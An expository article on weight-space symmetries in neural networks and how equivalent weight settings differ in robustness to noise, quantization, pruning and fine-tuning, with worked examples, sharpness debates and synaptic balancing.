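# Robustness from weight-space symmetries in neural networks

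## What weight-space symmetries are

A neural network computes its output from an input and many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network can do a useful task, such as labelling images or predicting the next word of a text. For nearly every network in use, infinitely many other weight settings give the same output for every input. A change from one such setting to another is called a weight-space symmetry, and the two settings are called equivalent weights. Robert Hecht-Nielsen studied an early case, the reordering of neurons, in 1990.

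Two networks with equivalent weights compute the same function, but they can react quite differently when their weights are changed in the same way. Such changes are common in practice. Engineers round the weights to save memory, delete some of them to save time, and train the network further on new data. An engineer might therefore ask whether some of the equivalent weight settings withstand these changes better than others, and whether one can be chosen without sacrificing anything else. This would clearly be useful for preserving ordinary accuracy. The same question arises for safety behaviour, which includes trained conduct such as refusing harmful requests, and the absence of knowledge that developers removed for safety.

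*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of the field, strictly defines a symmetry as a transformation g of the weights that leaves the network's output f unchanged, so that f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every weight setting θ and input x. The survey also describes looser kinds of symmetry, which preserve only the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or only the outputs on one batch of data.

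### Rescaling one neuron

The smallest useful example has one input and one hidden neuron:

f(x) = u · ReLU(v · x)

ReLU is the function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Pick any number a above 0, multiply v by a, and divide u by a. Then

(u/a) · ReLU(a · v · x) = (u/a) · a · ReLU(v · x) = u · ReLU(v · x)

The first step relies on positive homogeneity, the property that ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z) for every positive a. The property fails for negative a because ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

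If u = 2 and v = 3, an input of 1 gives 6. Rescaling with a = 10 changes the weights to 0.2 and 30, and the output is still 6. Adding 0.1 to u changes the output to 6.3 in the original network and 9 in the rescaled one. Adding 0.1 to v instead changes it to 6.2 in the original and 6.02 in the rescaled one. Rescaling has therefore made the output ten times more sensitive to changes in u and ten times less sensitive to changes in v.

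In a wider layer, each neuron has its own positive factor a, which multiplies its incoming weights and bias and divides its outgoing weights. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant, allows the same rescaling.

Many newer networks use smoother activation functions, and two of the most common, GELU and SiLU, do not allow plain rescaling. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies z by the logistic function of z. Both multipliers depend on z, so doubling the input does not double the output. GELU(1) is about 0.84, for example, but GELU(2) is about 1.95 rather than 1.68. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) classifies standard activation functions and lists neither as having a positive scaling symmetry.

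Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ask more generally which invertible matrices can be applied just before an activation function so that another matrix can undo the effect just after it. With no activation function, any invertible matrix qualifies. ReLU allows reorderings of the neurons combined with positive scalings, and the sigmoid allows only reorderings. They tested this on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point, and retraining the later layers for 50 epochs. The later layers performed much better after a random ReLU symmetry than after a random rotation. ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation mixes neurons, so no later matrix can undo the rotation for all inputs.

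### The catalogue for transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and feed-forward layers process each token by itself. Both read from and write to the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps for each token.

Reordering the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer doesn't change the function the network computes, provided each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights and the activation function treats all neurons alike. Reordering does little for robustness because it only moves the same weights to different positions, and independent noise of equal strength on every weight does equal harm in either order. Order can matter, however, when a quantizer rounds neighbouring weights in groups.

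Many recent feed-forward layers use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, "gate" and "up". The layer applies SiLU to the gate result, multiplies that by the up result, and sends the product through a "down" matrix. Because the up branch is linear, multiplying the up weights by c and dividing the down weights by c leaves the layer's output unchanged, as Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*. SiLU prevents any such rescaling of the gate matrix, which holds a third of the layer's weights. Reordering the neurons also preserves the output if all three matrices are reordered in the same way, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proves.

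Attention allows a larger set of symmetries. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares queries with keys to set how much each token attends to each other token, averages the values in those proportions, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. The averaging mixes tokens but not the coordinates within a value vector, so multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix M and the output matrix by the inverse of M leaves the head's output unchanged. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) merges such maps into the stored weights, so they add no computation at run time. In grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values, the heads in a group must also share M.

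Queries and keys would have the same freedom if they were compared directly, but most current models first apply rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation R between the query matrix and the key matrix in the comparison. A map M on one side and its inverse on the other then cancel only if M commutes with R, meaning MR = RM. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves one planar rotation and one scale factor for each pair of coordinates. They also prove that there are no other query–key symmetries, except for a negligible set of weights.

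According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), RoPE and grouped queries together reduce the number of free parameters in the symmetry between queries and keys from H·D² to G·D, for H heads of D coordinates in G groups. With 32 heads of 128 coordinates in eight groups, the number falls from 524,288 to 1,024. Some models also normalize queries and keys after projecting them. According to *WUSH-KV* (2026), if that normalization stays fixed, the only symmetries left are paired sign flips, which don't change the size of any coordinate.

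The last entry acts on the whole network at once. Most recent language models normalize the residual stream with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation preserves a vector's length, so it does not change the divisor. The gains do interfere with the rotation because they scale each coordinate separately, but one can first fold them into the weight matrices that come next. *QuaRot* (2024) then applies a rotation to every matrix that writes to the stream and the inverse rotation to every matrix that reads from it. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and a rotation interferes with that step. *SliceGPT* (2024) absorbs the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, turning LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

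The table gives the number of freely adjustable values in each symmetry for a model with a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, 14,336 hidden neurons per feed-forward layer, and eight key–value heads of 128 coordinates each.

| Symmetry | Where it holds | Free values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Any layer that treats its neurons alike | None (a choice of order) |
| Rescaling each neuron | ReLU and leaky ReLU, but not GELU or SiLU | 14,336 per layer, if the layer used ReLU |
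| Scaling "up" against "down" | SwiGLU, with the gate fixed | 14,336 per layer |
| Invertible map between values and outputs | Standard attention, one map per key–value head | 131,072 per layer |
| Scaled planar rotations between queries and keys | Attention with RoPE and no query–key normalization | 1,024 per layer |
| Rotation of the residual stream | RMSNorm, once its gains are in the weights | 8,386,560 for the whole network |

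Nobody knows whether the catalogue of symmetries is complete, and Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) call the general question open in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. ReLU networks, for example, have extra symmetries in special cases. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. Zhao, Walters and colleagues also construct weight changes that preserve the network's outputs only on a chosen batch of inputs, by changing one neuron and adjusting a few others to compensate. These changes are poorly suited to safety work, because a model could keep all its answers on a test set and still start answering harmful requests that aren't in it.

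Choosing among a network's equivalent weight settings can improve robustness only if training hasn't already found the most robust one. Theory gives some reason to doubt that it does. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, recount a known result for two-layer linear networks under idealized training with infinitely small steps. The sum of squares of a hidden neuron's incoming weights, minus that of its outgoing weights, never changes, so a neuron that starts out unbalanced stays unbalanced. In real models the imbalance can be modest. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, examined eight public models and found that equalizing the sizes of their paired matrices required scaling factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. Those factors apply to whole blocks of weights, and single neurons may be further out of balance.

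### What can happen to the weights

The simplest disturbance is noise, which means small random errors in the stored weights, for example from analog hardware or faulty memory. Absolute noise is the same size for every weight, as in the additions of 0.1 above. Relative noise is proportional to the weight, so a 5% error in u shifts the one-neuron network's output by 5% under either setting.

Quantization stores numbers in few bits by rounding them to a grid. A group of numbers usually shares one step size, called the scale, which is set by the largest number, so one outlier makes the grid coarser for the rest. Clipping the outlier keeps the grid fine but makes the outlier itself inaccurate. Rounding also breaks the equivalence between the original and rotated networks, because rotating and then rounding gives different numbers from rounding and then rotating.

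Pruning makes a network smaller by setting weights to zero or by removing neurons or attention heads. Kim took two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier, which made identical predictions, and removed 22 attention heads from each according to a gradient-based importance score. The two selections differed by four heads. After pruning, one model was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about chance for two classes. This was the largest gap in 14 such audits. It is stronger evidence that the score is unreliable than that the network is fragile, but the problem affects anyone who prunes by such a score.

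Fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually for harmless reasons such as teaching a model a company's house style. It is meant to change the function the model computes, but it may also unintentionally weaken safety behaviour.

Tampering is deliberately changing a released model's weights to remove its safety behaviour, for example by fine-tuning on harmful examples. An attacker can inspect the weights, try several methods, and apply symmetries, whereas accidental changes are not tailored to the weights. A setting of the weights that holds up well against noise could therefore fail against an attacker who rescales them before tampering.

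### What "free" means

A change of weights is strictly function-preserving if, in exact arithmetic, the new network gives the same output as the old one for every input. Such a change can still have drawbacks, because computers do not do exact arithmetic and the definition covers only the function the network computes.

Numerical error is usually the smallest of them. In a test reported in *KroQuant* (2026), rotating the input of RMSNorm and rotating the result back changed the output by at most about 0.0000017. For LayerNorm, without the conversion, the largest change was 0.92, which reflects a different function rather than rounding error. Extreme scale factors can cause problems even when the algebra is exact, because the common 16-bit floating-point format cannot hold a number above 65,504.

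Some function-preserving changes need extra layers or computation. The simplest example is inserting a matrix followed by its inverse, which leaves the output unchanged but takes memory and time. Rotating the hidden neurons of a SwiGLU layer also adds computation. The inverse rotation merges into the down matrix, but the rotation has to run every time the model is used, because the gate prevents it from merging into the earlier matrices. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *GaugeQuant*, measured a slowdown of 3.2–5.1% for the feed-forward block at the dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. In the residual stream, a single rotation for the whole network merges completely into the existing weights, but giving each block its own rotation, as *SliceGPT* does, requires an additional matrix on the path between blocks.

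Tests of a finished model don't reveal whether it has become harder to train. In the work on training trajectories, Kim took a partly trained language model with 123.8 million weights, rescaled its paired matrices, and resumed training. The loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 points worse than for the untouched copy. This harms an owner who wants to keep improving the model. Poor trainability might also help a defender against tampering, but an attacker who holds the weights can apply Kim's remedy, which is to periodically equalize the sizes of the paired matrices. This leaves the model's function unchanged, and in Kim's experiment it brought the final perplexity back to within 0.02 of the untouched copy.

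## Why networks with the same function react differently to changed weights

Two weights are enough to show why equivalent weights can differ in robustness. Take the one-neuron network from the previous section and keep the input x and both weights positive. ReLU then has no effect, and the output is

f(x) = u · v · x

Suppose uv = 1, so the network copies its input. The settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both do this, as does any other pair of positive numbers whose product is 1.

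### Absolute and relative noise

Add absolute noise to both weights: independent random errors e₁ in u and e₂ in v, each with mean 0 and variance s². The output becomes

(u + e₁)(v + e₂)x = (uv + v·e₁ + u·e₂ + e₁·e₂)x

Each weight multiplies the error in the other one, so a large u amplifies errors in v. When s is small the last term hardly matters, and the output has a variance of about

s²(u² + v²)x²

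The squared error in the output averages about s²x²(u² + v²), which is 2s²x² for (1, 1) and 100.01s²x² for (10, 0.1). If s is 0.01, the output is typically off by 1.4% in the first case and by 10% in the second. No setting with uv = 1 does better than (1, 1), because u² + v² then equals (u − v)² + 2, which is smallest when the two weights are equal. Synaptic balancing, which the next section describes, applies the same idea to whole networks.

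Relative noise gives a different result. Here the errors are u·e₁ and v·e₂, and the output is

u(1 + e₁) · v(1 + e₂) · x = uv(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)x

The variance depends only on the product of the weights, which is 1 for every equivalent pair. It is therefore about 2s²x² for (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and all the others, so rescaling the weights does not reduce it.

The same reasoning holds for networks of any size. Let θ be the weights, δ the disturbance and g a rescaling or rotation. The weights g(θ + δ) compute the same function as θ + δ because g is a symmetry, and they equal gθ + gδ because g is linear. So if the disturbance becomes gδ when the weights become gθ, the damage stays the same. A symmetry can reduce the damage only if the disturbance does not transform along with the weights.

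Gradients lead to the same conclusion. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2026) shows that multiplying a quantity inside a network by c divides the gradient of the loss with respect to that quantity by c, so the product of the two stays the same. A small error in a weight changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the error. Rescaling can therefore shrink the effect of an error of fixed size, but it doesn't change the effect of a relative error, because that effect depends on the product of the weight and its gradient.

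Many practical disturbances fall between these two cases:

- Rounding to a grid with a fixed step acts like absolute noise, while ordinary floating-point rounding is close to relative noise, because its error grows with the number.
- A shared scale behaves like relative noise if the whole group of weights grows together. Multiplying the group by ten also makes the step ten times coarser. Rescaling one neuron relative to others in its group can still help.
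- Setting a particular weight to zero does the same damage in every rescaled version of a network, since zero times any factor is zero. Rescaling matters for pruning because it can change which weights a pruning method selects.

### Curvature in the same example

The number u² + v² appears again when one asks how sharply the loss curves. Suppose that the network should copy an input of 1, and take half the squared error as the loss:

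L(u, v) = (uv − 1)²/2

The loss is zero wherever uv = 1. At those points the second derivative is v² with respect to u and u² with respect to v, and the mixed derivative is 1. The Hessian, the matrix of these derivatives, has eigenvalues 0 and u² + v².

The eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (u, −v). This is the direction of rescaling, in which one weight grows while the other shrinks in proportion, and the loss is constant along it. The other eigenvector is (v, u). At (10, 0.1), that is almost entirely a change in v, which agrees with the noise calculation.

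The effect of noise matches the curvature because, near a minimum, small absolute noise raises the average loss by about s²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue determines the worst rise that a small change of a given length can cause. It also limits the step size in training, which the section on fine-tuning covers. In the two-weight network, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so the sum equals the largest eigenvalue.

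Suppose the weights in a longer chain multiply to 1 and the loss is again half the squared error. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue at the minimum is then the sum of 1/w² over all the weights w. With ten weights of 1, it is 10. Shrinking one weight to 0.1 and enlarging the other nine equally to compensate raises it to about 105, nearly all of it due to the small weight. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that with weight matrices and no activation functions, the largest eigenvalue can similarly be arbitrarily high if one of the matrices is small enough.

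### The dispute over flat minima

Researchers call a minimum sharp if the loss rises steeply around it, and flat if it rises slowly. Many have used flatness to explain generalization, meaning good performance on data outside the training set. The idea goes back to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. Weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely without raising the loss much, so they take fewer bits to describe. A solution with a short description is less likely to have memorized random details of its training data.

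The two-weight network poses a problem for this explanation. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) generalize equally well because they compute the same function, but the second is fifty times sharper. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) extended this to ReLU networks in general. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number α and dividing those in the next layer by α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has positive curvature in at least one layer, so a small enough or large enough α can raise the Hessian's largest eigenvalue above any bound.

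Other definitions of sharpness have similar problems. One uses the largest rise in the loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. At (100, 0.01), changing v by 0.01 can reduce the output to zero, while the same change at (1, 1) shifts the output by 1%. Another definition uses the volume of the region around the minimum where the loss stays low. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.005 everywhere between the curves uv = 0.9 and uv = 1.1, and this strip has infinite area. Every minimum is therefore infinitely flat by this measure, so it can't distinguish good minima from bad ones.

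Defenders of flatness can point out that rescaling can raise u² + v² without limit but can never bring it below 2. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) similarly observes that scaling a whole layer leaves the ratio between the curvatures of two of its weights unchanged, so it cannot flatten every sharp minimum. These limits on rescaling suggest comparing networks at their flattest equivalent weights.

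That reply fails for some networks with normalization. Weight normalization, for example, divides a weight vector by its own length before using it, so multiplying the vector by 100 doesn't change the network's output, even if no other weights are adjusted. Dinh and colleagues note that the same minimum can then appear infinitely sharp or infinitely flat in those weights. Batch normalization, which standardizes a layer's outputs over a batch of data, also lets the incoming weights grow without changing the function, as Zhao and colleagues explain in their survey. Larger weights would then withstand noise of a fixed size better and better, though in practice the range of the hardware or number format limits their growth.

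A different reply is that ordinary training rarely ends up at the extreme settings. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) rescaled a fully connected network partway through training it to recognize handwritten digits. The rescaling made the network's sharpness spike, but further training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small batches, quickly brought it down again. This is consistent with the conservation law in the previous section, which assumes infinitely small steps. Real steps are finite, and at such a sharp point they moved the network off the set of weights with zero training error. The experiment supports flatness as a description of what training usually finds.

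### Measures that rescaling cannot change

The more ambitious response to Dinh and colleagues is to redefine sharpness so that equivalent weights get the same value. Adaptive sharpness, a worst-case version of relative noise, does this by measuring each weight's change relative to the weight's size. In the two-weight network, the changes are u·e₁ and v·e₂, with e₁² + e₂² at most ρ². For small ρ, the largest loss these changes can cause is about ρ² for every equivalent pair of weights.

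Several other measures are built similarly. The Fisher–Rao norm combines weights with their gradients, and relative flatness combines products of weights with second derivatives. Another measure uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in each weight. According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), the inventors of this measure also used it to regularize training.

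Some theorists combine raw sharpness with the size of the weights in PAC-Bayes bounds, which put an upper limit on a network's error on new data based on how it performs with noisy weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that simple rescalings which reduce sharpness often increase the norm of the weights, so the combination is harder to manipulate than sharpness alone. This protection is incomplete. In the two-weight network, the sharpness and the squared norm are both u² + v², so a rescaling that reduces one also reduces the other.

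A more general approach treats each family of equivalent weights as a single point in a new space, called a quotient. For the two-weight network, that point is the product q = uv, and the loss (q − 1)²/2 has a curvature of 1 at its minimum, regardless of how the product splits into u and v. Dong and Cheng (2026) develop this approach for networks with one hidden layer in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*. They separate any small movement of the weights into a part along the symmetry, which doesn't change the function, and a part that does. They have to exclude some special cases, such as neurons with zero weights and duplicate neurons.

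Adaptive sharpness corrects for scaling individual weights, but transformers have other symmetries. In an attention head, for example, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the value and output weights leaves the function unchanged. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) introduced geodesic sharpness to account for such symmetries. Like other sharpness measures, it is based on the worst change to the weights within a given distance, but it defines distance so that movement along a symmetry doesn't count. It also uses the shortest curved paths in the quotient by these symmetries instead of straight lines in weight space.

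They then tested how well the measure tracks the generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive value means sharper models tend to have larger gaps, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. The two versions of geodesic sharpness use different definitions of distance.

| Models tested | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness (two versions) |
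|---|---|---|
| 50 small "diagonal" networks on synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| 72 image classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 35 BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetries strengthened the correlation between sharpness and generalization in all three cases. But in two of them the sharper models generalized better, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Da Silva and colleagues cannot explain the change of sign and acknowledge that it limits the measure's usefulness as a predictor.

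In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained using weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat minima. The models trained with these methods were often sharper by the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, and they often generalized better. Among the ordinary models, flatness was associated with a small generalization gap. In a separate test on artificial data, they made the boundary between two classes tighter and found that sharpness could increase even when the models still classified everything correctly. They conclude that sharpness partly reflects how intricate a function the network has learned.

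Rescaling therefore explains only some of the conflicting evidence about flatness, because the link between flatness and generalization is still unreliable after researchers remove the effect of symmetries.

### Why raw sharpness still matters for robustness

Raw sharpness is informative about robustness to weight perturbations, which is a simpler question than generalization. On an analog chip that adds noise of a fixed size to every weight, the setting (10, 0.1) produces fifty times the output variance of (1, 1). An invariant measure gives both settings the same value, so it can't help an engineer choose between them. Dinh and colleagues rescaled weights to make good minima look sharp, as a criticism of sharpness as an explanation of generalization. An engineer can apply the same rescaling in reverse to protect a network from noise of a fixed size.

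Rounding can also affect networks with the same function differently. Rounding to multiples of 0.25 leaves the weights (1, 1) unchanged. In (10, 0.1), it leaves 10 unchanged but rounds 0.1 to zero, so the output becomes zero. If the rounding step were proportional to the size of each weight, rounding would affect both settings about equally. Relying on curvature therefore requires knowing how the hardware or number format determines the size of the error.

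Curvature also describes only small disturbances. If the noise is normally distributed with s = 0.1 and the network is at (10, 0.1), the second weight turns negative about one time in six, and ReLU then outputs zero. Neither the variance formula nor the Hessian accounts for this. For larger disturbances, measuring the damage directly is safer than predicting it from curvature.

Another limitation is that the Hessian of the loss on ordinary text measures only how sensitive ordinary predictions are to weight changes. Measuring the sensitivity of refusals of harmful requests would require a separate loss. Rescaling changes the Hessians of both losses by the same factors, but their curvature may be concentrated in different layers, so the best rescaling for ordinary accuracy may not be the best for refusals. Rescaling could therefore make a network more robust on standard tests without making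 its safety behaviour equally robust.

### What path products keep and discard

Rescaling a ReLU network changes individual weights but not path products. A path runs from an input through one neuron in each layer to an output, and its path product is the product of the weights along it. Paths can also start at biases. Path products stay the same because the two factors in a rescaling cancel along each path.

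The two-weight network has one path, with the product uv. This product is 1 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). It is enough to calculate the output for positive x, as long as the neuron is active. But the response to absolute noise depends on how the product is divided between u and v. The path product does give the lowest sensitivity to this noise that rescaling could achieve, since u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|.

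Path products also don't show which neurons are active. The setting (−1, −1) has a path product of 1 too, but ReLU turns the negative value −x into zero, so the output is 0 instead of x. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs the path products with a table of zeros and ones that records which paths are active for a given input, and together they determine the output.

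Their main result is that when weights change without switching sign, the total change in the outputs is at most the sum of the absolute changes in all path products, times the largest input value (or 1, if that is larger). The condition on signs is necessary because changing the weights from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) leaves the path product unchanged but reduces the output from x to 0.

Ordinary distance between weights is a much poorer guide to changes in the function than the path product. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart but give identical outputs. Moving from (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.11) covers a distance of only 0.01 but changes the output by 10%. The path product changes in line with the output in both cases, by 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

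Listing every path is impossible in a large network. With three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, a billion paths connect each input to each output. Gonon and colleagues don't need to list the paths when every weight either stays the same or moves toward zero, as in pruning or rounding toward zero. They can then calculate the sum of the changes with two passes through the network. Their result covers convolutional networks with skip connections and pooling, but not attention, so it does not apply to today's language models.

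### Why symmetries do not affect hostile inputs

An attacker can also change the input instead of the weights. Adversarial examples are images with small alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer, and jailbreaks are prompts that lead a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. No weight-space symmetry protects against either, because equivalent weights give the same output for every input. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is also the same, so an attacker who uses it to search for adversarial examples will find the same ones. Averaging the outputs of several equivalent networks doesn't help, because their outputs are identical.

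Zhao, Ganev and colleagues (2022) drew this conclusion in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* and turned to transformations that depend on the data and preserve the function only approximately. In preliminary experiments, ensembles of networks made this way were more robust to certain adversarial attacks. The gain was possible because the networks no longer computed exactly the same function.

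Symmetries can affect jailbreaks indirectly, once something else has changed the weights. If an engineer rounds the weights of two equivalent language models to four bits, the rounded models usually compute different functions, and one may refuse a harmful prompt that the other answers. The choice between equivalent weights can therefore affect how much of the original safety behaviour survives rounding, but it cannot make the model refuse a jailbreak that worked before rounding.

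## Balancing each neuron's weights against noise

The two-weight network withstands absolute noise best when its weights are equal. In *Synaptic balancing*, Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to whole networks, although they considered noise in the neurons' activity instead of the weights. They were studying the brain and wanted a rule that could make a circuit of noisy neurons more robust while preserving what it had learned. Their rule rescales each neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights incur equal penalties, and it also works for artificial networks.

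### The recurrent model

The network is recurrent, meaning that its neurons feed back into one another over time. The activities x of its N neurons and its output y follow the equations

τ dx/dt = −x + J φ(x) + W_in u

y = W_out x

Here u is the input, τ sets how fast activity changes, and J_ij is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The activation function φ acts on each neuron separately and must be positively homogeneous, as ReLU is. The term −x makes activity decay when nothing drives it.

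To rescale the network, choose a number h_i for each neuron and let H be the diagonal matrix of these numbers. The weights then change as follows:

W_in → exp(−H) W_in

J → exp(−H) J exp(H)

W_out → W_out exp(H)

Each recurrent weight becomes J_ij · e^(h_j − h_i). This is the familiar rescaling of neuron i by a = e^(−h_i), which multiplies the neuron's activity by a at every moment. The output weights cancel that change, so every input still produces the same output over time. All weights keep their signs, and absent connections stay absent. The eigenvalues of J and the product of the weights around any closed loop also stay the same.

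### Sensitivity to noise

Suppose small, independent random errors of equal variance disturb the activities. They alter the right-hand side of the first equation, which Stock and colleagues call f. The average squared change in f, divided by the variance of the errors, is approximately

S = average of ‖∂f/∂x‖²

The Jacobian ∂f/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to each activity, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of its entries. The average runs over the states that the network visits during its task. Stock and colleagues call S the sensitivity, and working it out gives

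S = Σ σ_j² J_ij² − 2 Σ μ_i J_ii + N

Here μ_i is the average slope of φ at neuron i, and σ_j² is the average squared slope at neuron j. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so both averages equal the fraction of time the neuron is active. Connections from rarely active neurons therefore add little to S.

Minimizing S over all possible weights would be difficult, because changing the weights also changes which states the network visits. Rescaling avoids this problem. It multiplies each activity by a positive number, which leaves the slope of φ unchanged, so μ and σ stay constant. Each neuron's connection to itself, J_ii, stays constant too. Only the first sum changes, and it is a total of separate costs:

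C = Σ c_ij, where c_ij = σ_j² J_ij²

Rescaling multiplies each c_ij by e^(2(h_j − h_i)). Exponentials of linear functions are convex, and so are sums of them with positive coefficients. C is therefore a convex function of h, so descent can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

S covers only the disturbance to the recurrent activity. Adding the same number to every h leaves J and S unchanged, but it enlarges the output weights and shrinks the input weights, so the same errors in the activities affect the output more. Stock and colleagues treat this as a separate trade-off that can be settled independently of C.

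### The balancing rule

Moving downhill on C requires one number for each neuron:

g_k = Σ_j c_kj − Σ_i c_ik

This is the total cost of neuron k's incoming connections minus the total cost of its outgoing ones. The rule increases h_k at the rate g_k, which changes the recurrent weights at the rate

dJ_ij/dt = J_ij (g_j − g_i)

If a neuron's incoming connections have a higher total cost than its outgoing ones, the rule shrinks the incoming weights and enlarges the outgoing weights. The change to each connection depends only on its own weight, the average squared slope of the sending neuron, and the values of g at its two ends. The rule uses no information about the task or the network's errors on it.

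Stock and colleagues argue that real neurons could follow such a rule. In experiments, strengthening one synapse often weakens others leading into the same neuron, as the rule predicts. The rule also predicts that the neuron's outgoing synapses become stronger. As far as they knew, no experiment had examined this.

The weights stop changing when g_k is zero for every neuron, which means that each neuron's incoming and outgoing costs are equal. This is the balance condition. Because C is convex, any balanced setting has the lowest C of all the rescaled versions of the network.

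A balanced setting exists if the network is strongly connected, meaning that a path of connections with positive cost leads from every neuron to every other. The rule never raises C, so no single cost can exceed the initial total. This limits how far h_j can rise above h_i wherever neuron j connects to neuron i. Because paths run in both directions between any two neurons, these limits combine to bound the difference between any two values of h. C must then have a minimum at finite h. Stock and colleagues also prove that the rule converges exponentially fast to a unique balanced setting.

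### Two neurons, and how much there is to gain

Suppose two neurons are always active and connect only to each other, with J_12 = 3 and J_21 = 1. Neuron 1 has an incoming cost of 9 and an outgoing cost of 1, so g_1 = 8. For neuron 2 these costs are swapped, so g_2 = −8. The rule therefore shrinks J_12 and enlarges J_21. Rescaling multiplies one cost and divides the other by the same factor, so their product stays at 9 and they become equal when both are 3.

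The total cost falls from 10 to 6, and both weights end up at about 1.73. The sensitivity S is this cost plus the constant N, which is 2 here, so S falls from 12 to 8.

In larger networks there is usually no formula for the lowest cost C*, but Stock and colleagues prove that it lies between two bounds:

Σ √(c_ij c_ji) ≤ C* ≤ C₀ − ‖g‖²/(8C₀)

C₀ is the initial total, ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared initial values of g, and the sum on the left runs over all ordered pairs of neurons. In the two-neuron example, the lower bound is 3 + 3 = 6, which is the true minimum, and the upper bound is 10 − 128/80 = 8.4.

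The bounds can be much looser. Suppose three neurons form a one-way ring whose connections have costs of 8, 1 and 1. Balancing makes all three costs 2, because their product must remain 8, and the total again falls from 10 to 6. The lower bound is zero, since no two neurons connect in both directions, and the upper bound is about 8.8. The upper bound never guarantees a reduction of more than a quarter, because ‖g‖² is at most 2C₀².

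Balancing also doesn't improve a network in which the cost from each neuron to another equals the cost in the opposite direction, because every neuron is already balanced.

### Why feedforward networks need their input and output weights

If the connection from neuron 1 back to neuron 2 is removed, the remaining cost is c_12 · e^(2(h_2 − h_1)). This approaches zero as h_1 − h_2 grows, so no finite h minimizes it. Under the balancing rule, the remaining connection keeps weakening, while the input weights of neuron 2 and the output weights of neuron 1 grow without limit to compensate.

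The network keeps getting more robust as measured by S, but its output gets worse because the very large output weight amplifies any noise in neuron 1. The same happens in every purely feedforward network, because signals never return to an earlier layer, so the network cannot be strongly connected.

The solution is to include the input and output weights in the cost. Baldi, Alexos and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Synaptic Neural Balance*, do this for feedforward networks, using the sum of squared weights as their basic example. Let A be the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights and B the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Rescaling by λ changes their total to

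λ²A + B/λ²

The product of the two terms is AB for every λ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ⁴ = B/A. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 3 and 4 and outgoing weights 12 and 16 has A = 25 and B = 400. The best λ is 2, which turns both pairs of weights into 6 and 8 and reduces the total from 425 to 200.

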